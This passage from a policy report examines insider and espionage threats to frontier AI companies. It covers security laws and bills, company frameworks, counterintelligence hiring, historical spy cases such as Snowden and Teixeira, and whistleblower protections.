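| Training on insiders | Before access, then yearly | Required | None specified |
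| Reporting a theft | Promptly | Within five days for a serious breach, such as stolen weights | Within 15 days, if access to or theft of weights leads to death or injury |
| Reporting a foreign approach to an employee | Required | Not specified | Not specified |
| Maximum penalty | Loss of approval for classified work | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

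Under SB 53, a company could lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service and have no duty to report it until somebody was hurt. A state that wanted the model for its own research might never hurt anyone with it. Both sets of rules also focus on weights, which Ding did not take.

### Would the bills before Congress change this?

The bills before Congress deal mainly with disclosure, audits and incident reports, and none was law in early December 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Congress has introduced many AI bills but made little progress towards enacting them.

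Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would require developers of frontier models to disclose information about the models and undergo audits by approved independent organisations, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). An auditor might examine how a company controls its staff's access, but the audit requirement would not itself require companies to vet staff. The draft would also override state laws for three years, which could remove even the modest duty in SB 53.

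A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, counts unauthorised access to model weights as a "critical safety incident" even if it harms nobody, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. This improves on California's definition. But an insider may have permission to open the weights she copies, so the law would need to make clear that taking them for somebody else counts. The theft of a training method would not meet this part of the definition.

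Senator Mark Kelly's bipartisan bill addresses insiders more directly. It would have the National Security Agency write a guide to protecting AI systems, with sections on model weights, insider threats and counterintelligence, PYMNTS reported. The guide could help companies that want to improve their security, but it would not by itself require anyone to vet engineers or report recruitment attempts.

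### What the companies promise

In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, recommends that companies guard against insiders by limiting each person's access, requiring joint approval for critical tasks, keeping records of permissions up to date, monitoring behaviour, labelling sensitive data and training staff. Labels might have helped Google, since Ding's lawyers pointed out that some of the files he took had none. The Forum's recommendations on insiders do not include checks before hiring, reports of foreign contacts or help for employees under pressure.

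Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which insiders its defences might not stop. In May 2025 it revised the security standard for its most capable models to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request more access, as well as insiders compromised by a state. An engineer with access to the weights whose family was threatened by a state would have fallen outside the standard on both grounds. The exclusions meant that the company did not promise to stop such people, not that it ignored them.

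Anthropic has since published a risk report and a security roadmap. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, praises the roadmap's openness but argues that it shows a wide gap between the company's current security and its goals for roughly the next year.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, uses RAND's security levels. It recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. RAND designed only level 3 and above to stop insiders, so under the framework a model that could help with biological weapons may not need protection from Google's own staff. In practice Google goes further and uses Facade to monitor its employees whatever a model's level.

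OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches its highest danger category, "Critical", or that the company expects to reach it. This applies even to models OpenAI never releases. *Closing the AI Security Gap* welcomes the requirement but finds the details of the extra security vague or missing. An outsider cannot tell from such a promise whether the company would, for example, limit access to the weights to 20 people or 2,000.

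### What the companies do

Companies have been hiring counterintelligence staff quickly. Anthropic hired 33 people for this work between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia hired 16. Reuters compiled these figures from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, as Ma reports. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

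The counts show growing effort, but they don't measure how well any company is protected. Some of the recruits may track foreign misuse of the companies' products rather than watch staff. The companies are also competing for a small group of specialists, many trained by the government, so some of their hiring may leave the government with fewer specialists.

Anthropic has hired from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own employees, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI also separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's laboratory for its most advanced AI has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

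OpenAI's training uses old spy cases, according to The Korea Daily. In one, foreign agents sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, and later tried sending other women and men. Such cases may help an engineer recognise a seduction, but not deal with a threat to her family. Anthropic requires more than one employee to authorise access to its core datasets, which would protect those datasets whether an employee was seduced or threatened.

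Anthropic acknowledged the risk of both planted and compelled insiders in the documents for its stock market listing. It wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", and warned that states or competitors could put pressure on staff after they joined. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings because investors can sue over omissions. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence than the warning about pressure because it describes something that had already happened, though some of those applicants may have wanted only a salary.

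### The complaints at OpenAI

Accounts from inside OpenAI suggest that its practice has fallen short of its promises. Five people told Reuters that staff had been warning senior managers and the board about weak security since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some staff came to believe that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

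They complained mainly about a shared repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have put off a thief, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool similarly, to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers.

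OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. Both accounts could be true, because a company can guard its weights well while hundreds of engineers can read about techniques they do not need. OpenAI seems to have taken the problem more seriously lately. In August 2026 an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve security infrastructure, according to one of the people Reuters interviewed.

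### Have the companies reached level 3?

Outside observers place the leading AI companies near level 3 on RAND's scale. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that most were between levels 2 and 3. By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly level 3. Neither estimate was based on an inspection of the companies.

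Anthropic had already adopted some measures from level 4. It allowed only approved programs to run on certain systems and limited how much data could leave, although it enforced that limit through its network rather than the hardware RAND recommends. But the same essay lists embarrassing lapses. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached the restricted model Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given an outside contractor. The company had also exposed source code by mistake.

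Level 3 is a plausible estimate for model weights but probably too generous for algorithmic insights. RAND's Level 3 for insights requires companies to divide their research into compartments, which is hard to reconcile with the repository that OpenAI's staff described. Even Level 3 may not stop an insider working for a state.

### What the government should provide

Former officials testified at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. They wanted more intelligence resources to protect AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

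AI companies compete with many other demands for those agencies' attention. David Feith of the Hudson Institute opened his written testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, with an imagined crisis over Taiwan in which Chinese drones rise from trucks and warehouses beside American bomber bases. An agency worried about such an attack may not have many officers available to help AI companies screen job applicants.

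Extra resources would also achieve little if information flowed only one way. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they already help companies guard against spies, but some executives call the help one-sided. If a company reports an approach to one of its engineers and never hears back, it cannot tell whether to warn her colleagues. The government may have good reasons for silence, such as protecting a source or an investigation, but it could still share more with a few people with security clearances at each company.

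Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks Congress should demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before granting the energy, financial backing and lighter regulation they want, according to CSET. He also wants federal cybersecurity standards, and policies to attract and keep talented people. Those aims could conflict if the standards excluded foreign researchers.

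### Should AI companies follow the same rules as defence contractors?

The best argument for stricter rules is that careful companies lose ground to their competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Ladish argued similarly in 2024, guessing that protection against the most capable states might cost a third of a company's AI budget, so that the only company to pay for it would fall behind its rivals. A rule that applied to all companies would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among those in the same country.

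Government oversight could also reach people whom an internal programme cannot easily investigate. The senior manager of a cleared site must hold a clearance, so officials can act if their relationships become a security concern. *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (Deeks and Eichensehr, 2026) calls on Congress to investigate whether important companies are at risk without knowing it.

OpenAI argues that it already has strong reasons to protect itself. It told Reuters that it is among the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. It also cited its recent actions as evidence that its programme works. The discovery of the device behind the television gives that claim some support.

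Part 117 would fit AI companies badly if it were extended to them unchanged. To be approved, a company must be sponsored by a government agency or an existing contractor, and it must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. The rule would cover model weights only if the government classified them. Contractors must then make "every effort" to keep foreigners out of jobs that may require access to classified information. Exceptions are rare and never extend to Top Secret material, so the rule would shut most foreign researchers out of an AI company's main work.

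The penalty would also be weak, because a company with hundreds of millions of paying or advertising-supported users could survive without new classified contracts, while a missile manufacturer might not. Lawmakers would need a different penalty, such as fines or the loss of the public support that Lohn describes.

Much of the defence contractor system would work at AI companies without security clearances or a ban on foreign employees. Congress could require each leading AI company to name a senior person responsible for insider threats, report suspected espionage and foreign approaches to the FBI, and certify an annual inspection that outsiders can check. These duties would cost far less than level 5 security. The law should also forbid companies from dismissing or demoting employees for promptly reporting that someone has threatened their family.

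## Have these programmes caught real spies, and what do they cost?

There is no reliable public count of the spies that insider threat programmes have caught. Official reviewers check whether agencies have set up the programmes that the rules require, which is easier to measure, and they keep finding gaps. In the known cases, newspapers, outsiders or luck often exposed the insider before the employer's own controls did. Much of the harm from these programmes falls on loyal staff, including some who report safety problems.

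### What official reviews found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined six parts of the Defense Department in *Insider Threats* (2015). All six had begun programmes based on the minimum standards, but only three had worked out what normal activity on their systems looked like. The department has since carried out all four of GAO's recommendations. The DoD Inspector General's *Assessment of the Military Services Insider Threat Programs* (2015) found that the armed services did not yet fully meet the standards either, and attributed this to a lack of guidance and money.

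After the Navy Yard shooting, the Pentagon set up a central office to collect reports of serious incidents from all its branches. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) examined 200 incidents that five of these branches should have reported to the office, and found that 85 reports had not arrived. Some of the others took more than two years to arrive. The branches sent in most of the missing reports after the audit. The auditors deliberately included many unreported incidents, so the true share of missing reports may be lower than 85 in 200. Most of the examples they describe involve violence or other misconduct, not spying.

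The Energy Department, which oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories, started its programme in 2014. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found that more than eight years later the programme still lacked seven required measures, although independent reviewers had given the department nearly 50 findings and recommendations. The department's security and counterintelligence offices ran separate parts of the programme. By May 2026 the department had fully met five of GAO's seven recommendations and partly met the other two. GAO closed four of the five because the department had issued a revised order with better instructions in December 2024, so those closures do not yet show better results.

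A more recent GAO review of how the Pentagon handles public data about its staff and operations found that eight of the ten bodies it examined had not assessed the threats across all the required areas, which include insider threats. Inspectors also carried out more than 4,600 security reviews of private contractors in fiscal year 2025 and recorded 815 violations, ExecutiveGov reported. Nearly 60 per cent of the violations were "data spills", in which classified information turns up on an unclassified system. These are mostly what one would expect from careless insiders.

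### Why successes are hard to count

A company that finds no spies for five years may have had none, may have frightened them off, or may have missed them all. Catching more spies than last year could mean that the programme has improved or that more spies are trying. If one company catches both of its two spies and another catches two of its ten, neither can tell whether it missed any.

Staged attacks, such as Google's exercise with 15 volunteers, avoid this problem because the organisers know how many attackers there are. But the people being tested may cheat. For years, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee earned excellent marks for repelling mock assaults, and their employer collected $2.2 million in bonuses. An official inquiry found that managers had told the guards in advance which buildings the attackers would target (Bunn and Sagan, 2014, *A Worst Practices Guide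 to Insider Threats*). An AI company that tests its monitoring should therefore keep the date and target secret from the monitoring team.

### Edward Snowden

In 2012 Edward Snowden maintained computer systems in Hawaii as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. His work included moving large numbers of files between servers, so bulk copying did not look strange. He removed more than 1.5 million classified documents, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), then flew to Hong Kong and gave some of them to journalists.

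The committee found that Snowden had used his administrator's access to search colleagues' personal drives, and had misled some of them into giving him their credentials. But his former team leader writes in The Cipher Brief's *Insider Threat Special Report Edward Snowden's Access to Secrets* that his access as an administrator did not extend to raw intercepts. Most of what Snowden disclosed came from presentations, training materials and other second-hand documents. Compartments seem to have protected some of the NSA's most sensitive material even from a system administrator.

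Snowden had earlier worked for the CIA, where a supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour over seven months. When he moved to NSA work in 2009, the NSA checked a shared clearance database too early to learn of the CIA's concerns, according to the House Intelligence Committee's full review. In 2010 the CIA refused him access because of an entry in that database. Investigators who completed a reinvestigation of him in 2011 never contacted his CIA supervisors, and their only character references came from his mother and girlfriend.

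Snowden and other critics reject the committee's conclusions, as The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported. The committee did not directly interview him or his NSA colleagues. It stresses that his mass downloads began two weeks after a reprimand, which fits the critical-path model. Whether he acted from resentment or from his objections to surveillance cannot be determined from the timing.

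The leak began only nine months after President Obama ordered agencies to set up insider threat programmes, so the NSA's later record is a fairer test. Its technology chief said in WGBH's *Officials* (2013) that the agency had put its sensitive equipment under two-person control and would "remove anonymity" from its network. Three years later the DoD Inspector General audited seven of the 40 measures the NSA had adopted and found two working, two partly in place and three ineffective. The NSA had not fully introduced software to monitor its administrators or reduced their number. Before the leak it had not known how many people had that level of access. Auditors also found unlocked server racks at three sites. The NSA replied that it had acted urgently and significantly reduced the risk, and that no plan could remove it entirely.

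### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. In 2022 and 2023 he posted classified documents to a private group on Discord, a chat service. He was not working for a foreign state. Colleagues had seen him reading intelligence reports that had nothing to do with his job, and supervisors had told him to stop.

The Air Force's inspector general concluded that several officials had intentionally failed to take required action on Teixeira's suspicious behaviour, and the Air Force disciplined 15 people, according to WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023). The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation* reports that the Air Force opened its investigation only after the leaked documents had spread to Twitter and other networks. Teixeira later pleaded guilty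 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

Better software might have helped, but people had already noticed what he was doing. The inspector general found that some of them kept quiet because they feared security officials would overreact. The engineer whose brother was questioned had a similar reason to say nothing about the visit. Supervisors and employees under threat may both report less to a security office known for being harsh.

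### Lessons from nuclear sites and bodyguards

Bunn and Sagan, who study nuclear security, draw ten lessons from failures at nuclear plants, banks, intelligence agencies and elsewhere. The first concerns "not in my organisation" thinking, their term for managers' belief that insiders are a problem only for other organisations. In 1984 Indian officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards away from the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, after she had sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. She refused because she thought the move would damage her reputation as a secular leader, and two of the guards killed her. The case is a better argument for checking every guard, however well liked, than for excluding whole groups, which would have the drawbacks already described for nationality rules.

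In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast. Two managers had to act together to open the vault, so the thieves took both men's families hostage. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Background checks would not have prevented the robbery. It shows that an attacker with enough resources can coerce both people in a two-person rule at once, which is another reason to choose the second approver at random and at the last minute.

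Organisations can also ignore obvious warnings. Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist who shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, had spent years defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues. His official appraisals were all positive, partly because writing a bad one caused trouble and he was about to move to another base. The FBI had seen his emails to a foreign terrorist, but two offices of an FBI task force each thought the other was watching his messages.

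False alarms can wear guards down. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through four fences at Y-12 and reached a building that stored bomb-grade uranium. They set off several detectors, but a new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them. An analyst who receives 50 false alerts a day may tire of checking them too.

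The remaining lessons concern mistaken assumptions about how security works in practice:

- Several insiders may act together, as they did in a 1998 attempt to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian weapons site.
- A single safeguard may be weaker than its maker believes. One company was confident that its radiation detector would catch a test sample, but it missed the sample three times out of five.
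- Insiders learn how the organisation looks for them. Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him.
- Staff bend rules to save time. Some nuclear guards switched off detectors because they were tired of false alarms.
- Well-meaning people do harm too. John Deutch, while director of the CIA, handled secrets on an insecure computer connected to the internet.
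- Prevention can fail, so an organisation needs a plan for afterwards. The accident plan for Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant called a severe accident "practically unthinkable", and its operators had barely prepared for one.

Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because something went wrong. Many organisations with tired guards and flattering appraisals presumably never suffer a disaster, so the cases cannot show how much each failing raises the risk. They are most useful as a list of things to test.

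### What first exposed the known cases

The table sorts ten of the cases in this text by what first exposed them. It leaves out David Zheng and Peter Williams because it is unclear what first alerted investigators to them.

| What first exposed the case | Insider |
|---|---|
| A routine sweep | Abdulrahman Alfozan (accused, not convicted): OpenAI's search team found a recorder |
| A log | Linwei Ding: Google noticed an upload from China, but closed the case until a tip arrived |
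| A colleague | Ana Montes: a co-worker voiced suspicions in 1996, but the Pentagon did not pursue them until 2000 |
| An online acquaintance | Chelsea Manning: a hacker she had confided in told the authorities |
| A source in a foreign intelligence service | Robert Hanssen: the FBI bought a Russian file on him |
| An investigation of somebody else | James Fondren and Dongfan Chung |
| Publication | Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira |
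| Chance | Anthony Levandowski: a supplier copied his former employer into an email by mistake |

The employer's own technical or physical checks gave the first sign of the insider in only two of the ten cases, and in one of those the employer then let the suspect go. Even if the ten were a random sample, two in ten would be compatible with a true share of about 3 to 56 per cent. But they are far from random, because they are cases that became famous, two of them because the insider's material was already public. A company that catches an engineer copying files may quietly dismiss her, and a government may keep a success secret so that it can use the same method again. Both habits make programmes look less effective than they are, while undetected spies make them look more effective.

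Montes and Ding each talked their way past an investigator after coming under suspicion, and Teixeira's superiors had seen enough to act. These cases suggest that, to catch more insiders, organisations could start by following up the warnings they already receive.

### What loyal employees pay

Governments often do not know what their programmes cost. GAO found that the Energy Department had not worked out what staff, money and technology its programme needed, and that its budget had no dedicated funds for the programme at the contractor-run weapons sites. Staff time is easier to estimate. If security rules take five minutes a day from each of 5,000 employees, they use up about 52 working years every year. That may be good value if the rules prevent damage like Snowden's, which by the House committee's estimate the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars repairing by 2016. But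 Bunn and Sagan quote one security specialist's guess that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. Employees who meet enough of these rules may start to ignore the useful ones. The stricter measures that an AI company might adopt, such as isolated networks, would delay research far more.

Monitoring also creates sensitive records about people who have done nothing wrong. The Navy decided not to tell the Pentagon's central office about a man whose criminal charges had been dismissed. The inspector general replied that the Navy should have reported him, because the rules make no exception for dismissed charges. A central record helps officials notice a pattern when someone moves between branches, but it can also stay on an innocent person's file for years. The records are also worth stealing, and Snowden took personal information about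 thousands of intelligence staff and contractors.

Innocent suspects suffer the most. While looking for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen, the FBI spent years investigating Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer, and the CIA kept him away from work for well over a year. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, after prosecutors charged him with mishandling nuclear secrets. He pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, but no court found that he had spied for China, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

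An employer can reduce this harm by keeping suspects' names within a small team, continuing to pay anyone it suspends, and setting a date to review each suspension. If it clears an employee, it should tell everyone who knew of the suspicion and restore the employee's access and project. These steps cost little compared with the salary of an experienced researcher who would otherwise leave.

### When the insider is reporting a safety problem

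The logs may look the same whether a researcher copies test results to steal them or to show a regulator that a model is dangerous. Five people told Reuters about weak security at OpenAI, and a programme designed to stop leaks would have had reason to look for them too. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says the document he shared was harmless, and that the company had earlier warned him over a memo to the board about poor protection against foreign theft. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal.

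Programmes can also treat sympathy for a leaker as a warning sign. In one case, Pentagon auditors thought a branch should have reported an employee who had written to senior managers idealising Snowden. The employee had also shown hostility towards colleagues and sudden changes in behaviour, so a report may well have been justified. But other employees who hear only about the letter may keep their own criticisms to themselves.

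In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies without such a process not to punish staff who went public, but accepted that staff should avoid releasing trade secrets unnecessarily.

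California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does less for other staff who discover a danger. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would go further by protecting people who report security weaknesses that could let a foreign state steal AI technology.

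Security officials reply that staff already have lawful ways to complain, and that someone who publishes secrets also hands them to hostile states. The House committee made this argument about Snowden. It found no evidence that he had raised his concerns about surveillance with any oversight official, and said that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with privacy. It also argued that the law would have protected him if he had come to Congress. Snowden says that he did raise concerns and that contractors like him lacked real protection. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which he had revealed and the official channels had not stopped, went beyond what Congress had authorised.

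The committee's point about volume still holds, because a person reporting a particular danger rarely needs a million documents and almost never needs a copy of the model weights. A company can therefore strictly limit copying and still protect people who report problems. Regulators could give employees a secure place to describe or show evidence, so that nobody has to send it through a personal account. The insider threat team should have no access to the reporting channel and no authority to find out who used it. If the team suspects an employee who has made a report, someone outside both the team and the employee's chain of command should decide whether the evidence of theft would justify an investigation if the employee had never made the report.
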